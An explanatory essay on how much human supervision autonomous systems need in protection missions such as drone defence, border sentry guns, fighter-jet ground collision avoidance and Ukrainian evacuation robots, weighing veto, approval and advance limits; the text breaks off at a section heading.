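# Human supervision of autonomous systems in hazardous or time-critical protection missions: how much oversight is appropriate

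## Protection missions and the ways people supervise machines in them

Human supervision of autonomous systems means directing, watching, correcting or confining machines that act on their own. It is hardest to settle in protection missions, which aim to keep people, places or vehicles from harm, such as intercepting a missile, guarding a perimeter or clearing mines. Armed forces, police, fire services and aircraft makers give parts of this work to machines because it can kill the person doing it, wear out their attention, or leave them too little time to act.

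An autonomous system is a machine that, once switched on, can choose and carry out actions without a further human command. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, defines them in nearly the same way, as weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The operator is the person whose job is to watch or direct the system during the mission. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the directive's definition the most commonly cited, but add that no definition is universally accepted and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that people disagree even inside the Pentagon.

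### Missions with force and missions without it

Some protection missions use force. Air and missile defence batteries shoot down aircraft, rockets and missiles. Warships carry radar-directed guns to stop missiles that get past other defences, and some tanks fire small charges at incoming anti-tank rockets. Counter-drone systems defend against small uncrewed aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* describes a "Fly Away Kit", packed in a container, that detects, tracks and intercepts drones and that the US military tested in Florida in September 2025. All of these systems fire mainly at materiel targets, meaning objects such as missiles, drones or vehicles, though an aircraft may have a crew. Armed sentry guns, which watch borders or fences, differ because their likely target is a person.

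Other missions protect people without attacking anything. Robots disarm bombs, clear mines, search collapsed buildings and carry hoses into fires. In a survey of remotely operated robots, Sheridan (1989) listed firefighting, policing, nuclear power and undersea work among their uses. Many such robots are barely autonomous, since a person steers them from a safe distance. At the other extreme, a fighter jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system computes when the aircraft is about to hit terrain and pulls it up if the pilot has not. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides on military air accidents, presents the long delay in introducing that system as a case in which people died because of distrust of automation.

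A false alarm has different consequences in the two groups. A mine-clearing robot that mistakes a buried can for a mine wastes an hour, while an air-defence battery that mistakes an airliner for a missile can kill everyone aboard. In both groups a missed threat can also kill, so making the machine more hesitant isn't enough to make the mission safe. Most of the argument about supervision concerns the use of force, because a false alarm there can kill. A single engagement shows where a person can take part.

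### One engagement from detection to assessment

An engagement is one use of force against one target, from detection to effect. Military writers call its sequence of steps the "kill chain". On October 17, 2023, Iranian-backed militias sent two one-way attack drones, which carry explosives and crash into their target, at al-Asad airbase in Iraq. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) uses that attack to open its account of how American forces defend against drones. The steps below largely follow that account.

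To detect a drone, a sensor has to pick it out of the background. Pettyjohn and Campbell say this is often the hardest step, because engineers tuned existing air-defence radars to find fast, high-flying jets, and small drones fly low and slow. Radars designed to find small objects detect them only at short range, and clutter produces false alarms.

*Track.* The system joins successive detections into a path, with a speed and a heading.

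*Identify.* Someone or something has to settle what the object is: a hostile drone, a friendly one, a light aircraft or a bird.

*Decide.* The defenders choose whether to attack and with which weapon. In The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, an extract from a military reference book, final approval comes at this step, after a last check of the target's identity. The approval must comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may fire.

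*Act.* A gun or an interceptor fires, or a jammer disrupts the drone's navigation or radio link.

*Assess.* The defenders check the result and may then declare an all-clear, shoot again or warn the threatened sites. At al-Asad, the defenders shot down one drone quickly, but the second, though damaged, got through and injured several soldiers.

All of this usually takes minutes. The part that matters for supervision, the decision window, is even shorter. It runs from the moment someone can judge the threat to the last moment a response can work.

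### The same drone under approval, veto and advance limits

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A drone flies towards a base at 50 metres per second, and a radar detects it 9 kilometres out, so it will arrive in 180 seconds. Tracking and identification take the first 60 seconds, and the interceptor needs the last 30 to launch and reach the drone, which leaves a decision window of 90 seconds.

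Under *approval*, the machine may not fire until the operator agrees. When the screen labels a track "hostile drone", the operator has 90 seconds to press a button. If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a second alarm on another screen, the weapon does not fire and the drone hits the base. The same happens if the radio or data link between operator and weapon fails before the operator agrees. If the link fails afterwards, the weapon can still finish that one engagement. The Department of Defense included this distinction in the 2012 edition of its directive, under which a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications must not pick targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

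Under *veto*, the machine fires unless the operator stops it. The same track appears with a countdown, and if the operator does nothing, the interceptor launches and the base is probably safe. But if the object is a friendly drone whose transponder, the radio beacon that identifies an aircraft, has failed, the operator's inattention leads to its destruction. Under approval, the drone would have survived. Choosing between approval and veto is largely a matter of deciding which mistake should result when the operator isn't paying attention.

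A failed link causes more difficulty under veto than under approval, because the weapon cannot distinguish an operator's silent consent from a lost connection. Engineers can get round this by having the operator's console send a regular signal that confirms the connection, but a commander must still decide before the mission starts what the weapon does when that signal stops. Neither default is obviously right, because a weapon that keeps firing has no supervisor, and one that holds fire lets an enemy disable the defence by jamming the link.

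*Advance limits* are set before the mission and specify permitted targets, area, duration and rules, with or without an operator watching. A commander might allow the weapon to fire only at objects flying below 1,000 metres and slower than 80 metres per second, within 5 kilometres of the base, between dusk and dawn, with no friendly transponder signal. The weapon fires when the drone meets every condition, but a medical helicopter with a broken transponder would meet them too. If the limits are the only control, the operator normally does nothing, and a failed link does not affect the engagement with the drone. It does affect the next engagement, because nobody can withdraw the permission.

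The Department of Defense partly addresses this by requiring its weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or ask the operator for further input. If the link is down, it can only break off. This requirement helps when the drone flies out of the permitted area, but not with the helicopter, which stays within every limit.

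In practice, missions combine these forms of supervision. A veto nearly always operates within limits set in advance, and a crew may switch a battery from approval to veto as an attack grows. A lost link can also change the form of supervision without anyone choosing it, even in missions that don't involve force. ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, from a 2015 workshop on uncrewed vessels, sorts supervision into attended (vigilant people watch continuously), monitored (an operator checks at intervals and relies on alarms) and independent (people review the vessel's status now and then). A vessel without constant telemetry, the stream of data about its condition, cannot count as attended, even if people are watching the console. In war, as Hepworth and colleagues point out, an adversary has every reason to attack the persistent, high-bandwidth connection that direct control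 depends on.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had terms for these arrangements long before armed drones. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share the work of operating remote underwater vehicles, and proposed a ten-level scale. Later writers usually quote the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table condenses that version and adds a column for what happens when the operator does not respond.

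| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
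| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

Approval is level 5 on the scale and veto is level 6, but the entry in the last column reverses between them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, mainly criticise the scale for presenting this as just another step, when the human's role changes in kind.

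The scale does not account well for limits set in advance. A level 10 machine that may fire for only one hour over an empty stretch of sea gets the same rating as one with no restrictions, though hardly anyone would call the two equally supervised. STS Roundtable, a network for research on people and technology at work, quotes Sheridan as surprised at how seriously others took the levels. It also objects that a single scale from 1 to 10 implies that more automation always means less human control.

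Parasuraman and colleagues addressed a different weakness, that one number cannot describe a whole system. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The steps of an engagement fit these stages fairly well. Detection is acquisition, tracking and identification are analysis, and decision and action follow. Assessment then starts the cycle again.

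One system can therefore be highly automated in detection and barely automated in decision-making. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Ukraine has fixed microphones to mobile phone towers across the country to detect and track Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones by their distinctive engine noise. No human listener could cover that area. A gun crew that receives a track can still decide entirely by itself whether to fire. The reasons for automating the two stages differ because detection requires sifting a great deal of noise quickly, while the decision to fire depends on context, law and the possibility that the label on the screen is wrong.

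Some aircraft systems that involve no weapons also split the task between machine and human. A terrain warning system detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and sounds a "pull up" alarm, but leaves the action wholly to the pilot. Honeywell engineers planned to automate that final stage for airliners as well. In the design that Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described, the aircraft would wait at least six to nine seconds after the alarm before pulling up, so that the pilot always had the first chance to act.

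However, the later stages depend on the earlier ones. An operator who approves an engagement bases that decision on the picture the earlier stages produced. If the software has labeled a friendly aircraft as hostile, the operator may have full authority to refuse the engagement but see nothing on the screen that would prompt a refusal.

### What "human in the loop" leaves out

Popular and official writing mostly reduces these arrangements to two phrases, "human in the loop", which usually means approval, and "human on the loop", which usually means veto. Baum and Laux instead distinguish the two by cause and effect. A person is *in* the loop if the process can produce no output without their contribution, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent or change it, which is compared to a switch. A compulsory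 signature counts as a gate even if it has become routine. An operator with a veto who watches and lets a shot go has made no causal difference to that shot, but still matters because they would have stopped a bad one.

Baum and Laux class advance limits as a further kind of corrective control, which shapes the conditions for future decisions rather than any single decision. In their example, a car's emergency brakes act too fast for a driver to intervene, but a person who can adjust the trigger distance beforehand has some control over them. They add that people must be able to inspect how the machine behaves and revise the limits; a limit that nobody can revise is only part of the design.

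Other writers use these phrases differently. *Warfare* (2026) classes a self-aiming rifle that will not fire until a human has selected the target as an "on the loop" weapon, but by Baum and Laux's test that human is clearly in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity*, written around 2014, warned that "in the loop" could mean pressing a button to start an attack (approval) or merely programming a weapon for a mission (advance limits), which are the two arrangements furthest apart.

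*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an information loop, in which a person hears what is going on, from a control loop, in which the person's instruction changes what the machine does. Someone copied on an email is in the loop only in the first sense. A supplier can truthfully say that its weapon has a human in the loop even if that person is only kept informed.

Even when "in the loop" is used precisely, it has to refer to a particular decision. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. The driver must approve the first decision, can override the second and can at most set limits on the third. A person can also be in the loop without exercising any judgement, for example by clicking "approve"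 on everything. Operators are prone to both complacency (checking too little because the machine has usually been right) and automation bias (following its advice against the evidence). Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect better than a perfunctory approver. That is possible, but it depends on how people perform at the console, which cannot be determined from definitions.

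There are three views on how much supervision protection missions need. The first is that machines acting under a human veto protect better than people do alone. The second is that a person should approve every use of force before it happens. The third is that people should exercise control mainly by setting limits beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues defend this third view as "meaningful human command", and an essay in War on the Rocks defends it as human judgement in authorising force before a weapon is deployed.

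## The case that supervised machines protect better than people alone

Most people who hold this view still want a human involved. They argue that people do some protective jobs badly, such as watching an empty fence at four in the morning, reacting within a second or driving down a mined road, and that machines should do those jobs while a person keeps the power to stop them. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, offers the autopilot as a model because it has extended pilots' endurance and still lets them take over at any moment.

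A protection mission can use a person alone, a machine alone, or a machine with a human supervisor. The case for a human veto requires the supervised machine to protect better than both of the others. If it outperforms only the person, the improvement may come entirely from the machine. Most experiments and service records compare only two of the three.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more and more of the blips as a flight went on. The survey *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

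Mackworth's Clock Test (1948) was deliberately dull. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step each second, and had to report each time it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes. Observers who watched for two hours caught about 85 percent of the skips in the first half-hour and about 75 percent in the second, and their detection rate then declined slowly until the end. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

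In other groups, people who rested for half an hour between two half-hour watches recovered fully. A telephone call after an hour, urging the observer to try harder, sharply improved performance. But warning people beforehand to be on high alert whenever an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" made no difference.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 later experiments together. On average, the share of signals that observers detected fell by 10 percentage points during the watch. Half of that loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. The loss was much larger in the studies whose observers began by catching 90 to 99 percent of signals, where Teichner's curve levelled off at about 70 percent. By Teichner's original criteria, none of the studies was really acceptable, because experimenters had given people too little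 practice and had seldom measured how well they could detect the signal before the watch began.

An observer may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from the background (a loss of sensitivity) or because they want to be surer before they report one (a stricter criterion). A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues examined only sensitivity, using 138 test conditions from 42 studies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports the average decline as 0.71 standard deviations.

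Klein and Feltmate themselves are less sure that sensitivity falls. Observers in many of these experiments raised so few false alarms that the estimates are shaky, and someone who has stopped looking at the screen produces much the same results as someone whose sensitivity has dropped. The distinction matters to a commander because orders or rewards might persuade a guard who is reluctant to raise the alarm to report more, but they won't help one who can no longer tell an intruder from a bush.

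*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database, only four of them from real workplaces. Two of the four concern radar, and their results conflict. One found a decrement after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft, but it gave few details of its methods. The other mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data for 16 operators and found no decrement.

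A rested person on a short watch is therefore a better guard than advocates of automation sometimes suggest. Losing 10 points matters, but half an hour off restores them. These breaks, however, require more people. A post that needs someone awake around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people on 40-hour weeks. If each of them alternates half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the post needs more than eight, before anyone falls ill or goes on leave. An army with hundreds of posts cannot easily find enough people.

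### Sentry guns on the Korean border

South Korea has this problem along a border of about 250 kilometres, and its population of young men is shrinking. Its armed forces had about 450,000 troops in 2025, a fifth fewer than six years earlier. In 2006 the manufacturer Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry with cameras, a thermal imager, a loudspeaker for challenging strangers and a machine gun. The army tested it on the border in 2010. Accounts differ on whether the gun could fire on its own, but the company said at the time that it could not.

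A second South Korean firm, DoDAAM, built a larger turret called the Super aEgis II. According to the firm, it can find a person in complete darkness at more than two kilometres. DoDAAM's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but every customer had asked for safeguards. With these added, an operator had to type in a password and give the order before the turret would shoot. The firm's buyers thus wanted the machine's endurance for detection but kept human approval for the use of force. Their preference supports using machines to keep watch, but it is not evidence for letting them fire unless a person vetoes the shot.

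Tireless detection also doesn't help much if the people responding to it fail. On January 1, 2022, a man climbed the fence into North Korea. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff later said that surveillance cameras had recorded him several times and that a sensor had raised an alarm. Nobody noticed him on the screens at the time, and the soldiers who went to check the fence reported nothing wrong. One incident can't establish a failure rate, but it shows why the sensor's detection rate alone is a poor measure of how well the whole system works.

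Machines also have limits. A sentry turret does not get bored, but it needs batteries, which run down, or a power cable, which an attacker can cut. Fog and heavy rain shorten the range of its cameras. Animals and moving branches cause false alarms, and someone has to clean the lenses, replace worn parts and load the ammunition. Keeping a machine running for long periods can even require more people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including pilots, mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. It is a real gain that those people can work in shifts and mostly in safety, but an army that expects sentry machines to reduce the number of troops it needs has to count the support crew too.

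### Pulling up before the ground

The best evidence on speed comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses no weapon. It is usually obvious what would have happened if Auto GCAS had not acted quickly, while outsiders can seldom check this for missile and drone defences, which also have to act quickly.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. *Auto GCAS*, an account by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, attributes 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. High acceleration can make a pilot pass out within seconds by draining blood from the head, and a diving F-16 may hit the ground before the pilot wakes.

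According to the FAA VAIL Project, a technical guide to such systems, Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up now, rather than extending its present course. Engineers build that prediction from simulations or test flights of the manoeuvre. The computer compares the predicted path with a terrain map stored on board. The autopilot takes over only when that path is about to stop clearing the ground. It then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

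A simplified example shows how late this is. A jet flying at 200 metres per second dives at 30 degrees towards flat ground, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. Gravity uses up about 1 g of the 5 g pull, which leaves roughly 40 metres per second squared to bend the flight path upwards. The radius of that curve is the speed squared divided by the acceleration:

200² ÷ 40 = 1,000 metres

An aircraft pulling out of a 30-degree dive on a curve of that radius loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 134 metres of height. If rolling upright and building up the pull take one second, it loses another 100 metres. With an added margin of 16 metres, the recovery must begin at 250 metres, two and a half seconds before impact. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up well before that, say at 400 metres. By the time the system can detect that the pilot isn't going to act, it is too late to ask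 the pilot before starting the recovery.

Engineers chose not to increase the safety margin by making the system act earlier, because fighter pilots often fly low and steep on purpose, and an aircraft that repeatedly takes control is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. The FAA VAIL Project describes two design rules. Under "Do No Harm", the system switches itself off when its data may be unreliable, for instance when it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is. Under "Do Not Interfere", it acts only when a collision is imminent. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in the system, describe a "nuisance budget", a limit on the needless interventions a design may impose on its pilots.

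The pilot can override the recovery, so this is supervision by veto. But the veto played little part in the best-known rescues, because the pilots were unconscious and the machine was working alone for a few seconds. In one, a student pilot passed out during a mock dogfight over Arizona while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. The system had already begun to pull the jet up when he came round and added to the pull. "I think I'm waking up from my bed," he later told NASA engineers, in an account that AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, published. Popular Science describes two more pilots who fainted over Nevada within six months of each other and survived in the same way.

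The highest count available is in EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, which credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s, and the F-22 has a single seat, so the total is 16 pilots since late 2014. Lockheed Martin has an interest in a high number, but this is one of the few cases where a maker's figure is easy to believe, because an unconscious person in a diving jet has almost no other way to survive. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. That figure deserves more caution because it is a forecast from one of the organisations that developed the system.

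Militaries want automatic ground collision avoidance in more of their jets. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will start fitting the system to two more types of jet, and Israel will put it in its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). After Taiwan lost an F-16 at sea in January 2026, it wrote to a senior American general to ask for faster work on its own version, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

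These rescues show that a pilot with an automatic backup does better than a pilot alone. They don't show that adding an override improves on the machine alone, and some evidence suggests it may not always do so. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the team that tested an early version on an F-16 first let the pilot override it in every situation, because pilots insisted on final authority. The team changed its mind after extensive testing and conversations with F-22 test pilots. One plausible reason is that a pilot who has lost track of which way is up may feel certain the machine is wrong and fight a recovery that is saving their life. An override is still useful when the terrain map is wrong or the sensors fail, so the best arrangement depends on whether pilot disorientation or these faults are more common.

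### Robots in place of people

Most of the recent figures on machines that take over dangerous work come from Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It* reports the Ministry of Defence's 2026 total of more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions by uncrewed ground vehicles. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), published by Meanwhile in Ukraine, shows monthly missions rising from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. In November there were 31,769, or about one every 82 seconds, according to h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026). The same article reports that National Guard units used robots to evacuate 499 soldiers and deliver almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo.

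Lorries and pickups cannot drive all the way to the front because drones attack them. Soldiers used to carry food, water and ammunition over the last few kilometres on foot, and the wounded had to come back the same way. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how robots took on this work. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the monthly load moved by the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots rose from 30 tonnes to 300, and the brigade says that robots now carry out all of its battlefield evacuations. About 95 percent of its robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat.

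One soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His side lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh covered 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. If rescue teams had gone on foot instead, the six failures might have killed more than the one person they were trying to save, and a commander would probably have stopped after the first or second. Bidochko argues that losing a robot does not create another casualty. Robots also let people attempt rescues that they would otherwise refuse.

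But the robots are slow and unreliable. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away. A drone hit it and it briefly lost communications on the way, though the wounded soldier survived. No medic can change a dressing or loosen a tourniquet on a journey like that. According to Bidochko, mines, gunfire, rough ground and broken radio links frequently destroy robots. Somebody then has to build, charge and bring forward each replacement.

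The mission counts also come from an army at war. Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verifies the entries, which provides some assurance. But units earn points for the missions and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to record every trip. The counts also don't show how many missions failed, or how many a person would otherwise have made. Official tallies can be inconsistent even on simpler matters. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, compares that claim with the Ukrainian General Staff's own count, which had reached only 3,213 since 2022. Both numbers can't be right if they count the same thing. The growth in robot missions is too large to be a product of record-keeping alone, but it can't show how many lives the robots saved.

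Civilian work offers a smaller and better documented case. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, melted fuel from the 2011 disaster still gives off enough radiation to kill anyone who stays near it for long. In November 2024 the plant's operator, TEPCO, used a telescopic robot to bring the first sample out of a reactor building, about 0.7 grams of an estimated 880 tonnes. The first attempt, that August, was stopped before it began because workers had lined up the pipes that push the robot inwards in the wrong order. The robot's cameras failed in September, causing another delay. No person could have done the job by hand, so the supervised robot was clearly better than people alone. But people still had to work near the reactor to set it up.

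In nearly all this work, people steer or closely direct the machines. The work is strong evidence for keeping people away from danger but much weaker evidence for autonomy, since a fully remote-controlled robot protects its driver just as well. Autonomy helps when the radio link breaks or when there are more robots than drivers.

### Arkin's argument for holding fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, extended the point about danger to the use of force. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not expect them to be faultless.

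The central step in the argument is that a robot, unlike a soldier, has no need to defend its own life. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint sees a car approach without slowing down. The driver may be a bomber, or may be frightened, drunk or unable to read the sign. Waiting gives the soldier more information but also raises the risk of dying, so a reasonable person may shoot while still unsure. Designers can program a robot at the same checkpoint to wait until the car stops or the bomb goes off, even if the robot is destroyed, to avoid a wrongful killing. Arkin added that a robot feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and that it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

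Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor" that would check each attack proposed by the robot's other software against rules drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and block any attack the rules didn't permit. The design let human operators override the result, and Arkin wanted such robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow kinds of mission.

The argument about self-defence is sound for missions in which the machine is the only thing at risk. It is much weaker when the machine is protecting people. A robot guarding a field hospital cannot wait and absorb the blast if a car bomb is heading for the patients, and an air-defence battery that holds fire for longer puts other people's lives at risk. In those cases waiting is as dangerous for the people under protection whether a soldier or a machine does it, so it doesn't help that the machine has no need to protect itself.

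The advantage also comes from having a robot at the checkpoint instead of a person, not from the robot's autonomy. A person who watches the car through the robot's camera from a bunker is in no danger either, and can wait just as long. Visser mentions a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun that held back Russian troops for several months. A human operated it remotely throughout. Defenders of full approval can therefore accept nearly everything Arkin wrote about fear and self-preservation. Autonomy would be justified only if the robot could decide faster or more accurately than the person in the bunker, and Arkin's claim that it eventually could was a forecast.

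### Success on narrow tasks

Machines have done best on tasks with a clear answer, such as whether the pointer skipped or whether the aircraft will hit the hillside. A man walking towards a border fence at night is harder to judge. He may be an infiltrator, a defector or a farmer looking for a cow, and the thermal image is the same for all three. Whether anyone should shoot depends on which he is, and software that only detects him, even at two kilometres with perfect reliability, does not establish that.

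Visser favours more autonomy but wants a human to make the final decision, which for lethal force is closer to requiring approval than to allowing a veto. In Visser's view, data collection can be automatic, but deciding what matters most depends on politics, personalities and the wider conflict, and the laws of war require someone to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Visser's examples of people and machines working well together are hypothetical, so they illustrate the division of labour but don't test it.

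Supporters of the veto reasonably answer that the machine doesn't need judgement, because it handles only the clear cases, which are most of them, and the supervisor steps in when something looks odd. That arrangement depends on the supervisor noticing the odd case, which is a rare signal in a long run of ordinary ones, much like the skip of Mackworth's pointer. A supervisor watching a screen may tire just as a guard at the fence does. *Vigilance and Target Detection* says of automated equipment in general that instruments can take over the search for targets, but the old problems of vigilance return whenever the instruments malfunction or something unusual happens.

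## The case for human approval of every use of force

Many people who favour requiring human approval start from the principle that a machine should not choose whom to kill, even if it chooses well. Requiring approval is also an obvious remedy if supervisors tend to miss the one case that needs a veto.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition with more than 300 member organisations according to its *About Us*, campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) calls for a treaty that "rejects the automation of killing", but the coalition's detailed demands are narrower. Its guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), asks governments to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons designed to target people, and to regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign,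 wants the same two bans, plus rules that keep every other autonomous weapon under "meaningful human control".

Governments are often vaguer. Seventy states told the UN General Assembly in 2022 that humans must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" over weapons, but their joint statement did not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch criticises the Pentagon's directive for requiring "appropriate levels" of human judgement without defining them. Ukraine's rule is firmer and prohibits fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal.

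The campaigners' firm demand is that a person must choose every human target. How far approval should extend beyond that depends on which of four arguments one accepts.

### Judging who may be attacked

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians who are not taking part in the fighting, and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. A person's status can change within seconds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises their hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements may look much the same to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to talk.

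Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes the same argument from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers judge such scenes by inferring intent, while software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

However, the story behind that title complicates the case for human judgement. In August 2009 the platoon was 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in, snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos approved the shot, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos concedes that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. That supports having software advise the person who decides, but it doesn't show that people decide more accurately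 than machines. Ramos also claims that AI cannot replace human judgement in close combat at all, but that is a prediction about software that is improving quickly.

The Red Cross rejects comparing humans with machines, and with it Arkin's hope that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Its background paper (ICRC, 2021) proposes instead comparing people who choose the specific targets of their weapons with people who do not. In the second case, the commander has to judge whether a strike is lawful without knowing who will trigger it, or when. That is a real handicap when the targets are people, but the Red Cross offers no error rates to show whether it leads to more wrongful deaths. The argument also depends on the person approving the shot being able to see the context, and an operator looking at a blurred thermal image may not be able to.

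### Death by algorithm

The second argument is moral and applies whatever the error rate. The Red Cross holds that a decision to kill must involve deliberation by someone capable of moral responsibility, and that without it nobody has recognised the victim's dignity. It calls the alternative "death by algorithm". It adds that people can show restraint. A sniper may decide not to shoot an enemy soldier who is carrying soup to a trench, even though the shot would be lawful. A machine that fires at everything matching its target profile (the sensor readings that define a target) will not make that exception.

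More accurate software doesn't answer this objection, but an artillery crew that shells a map reference doesn't deliberate about any of the individuals it kills either. A defender of approval can correctly reply that the crew's commander at least chose that place at that moment, but this makes the difference one of degree. Approval alone also doesn't meet the objection, because an operator can press "agree" without deliberating.

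The case for human approval is hardest to defend if an autonomous sentry would kill fewer innocent people than human guards do. Someone who puts dignity first would then have to accept some extra deaths to avoid killing by machine, which they consider worse. Neither the Red Cross nor the campaign says how many extra deaths would be too many.

### Someone to answer for the shot

Ramos told the commander at once that the order to fire had been Ramos's own decision and responsibility. Human approval makes such an answer possible because it ties each shot to a named person, a time and the information on the screen. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that if a drone picks its own target, its operators have chosen "a target category, not a victim", and it becomes hard to say who intended the death.

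Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes the opposing view that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for everything it does. Courts may struggle to apply this principle, but it is morally quite reasonable. An army can tell a commander before the mission that the commander will be responsible for every shot. The argument from responsibility is therefore a stronger reason to make somebody accept responsibility beforehand than to make somebody approve each shot. Requiring approval can even misplace blame, if an operator with a few seconds to decide is held responsible for the software's labeling error.

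### Machines that answer machines

The fourth argument is that requiring human approval can slow escalation. Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats that return fire automatically. A faulty sensor on one boat registers a shot that nobody fired. The boat shoots, the other side's boats respond within a second, and both fleets are fighting before either duty officer has time to make a call. If each shot needed approval, people could ask what had happened before allowing the boats to fire.

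The Red Cross lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons but gives no example of it and no estimate of its likelihood. The mechanism is plausible. Frightened people can also escalate a crisis, but they do so more slowly, and the delay gives their superiors a chance to intervene.

### The same arguments applied to a missile

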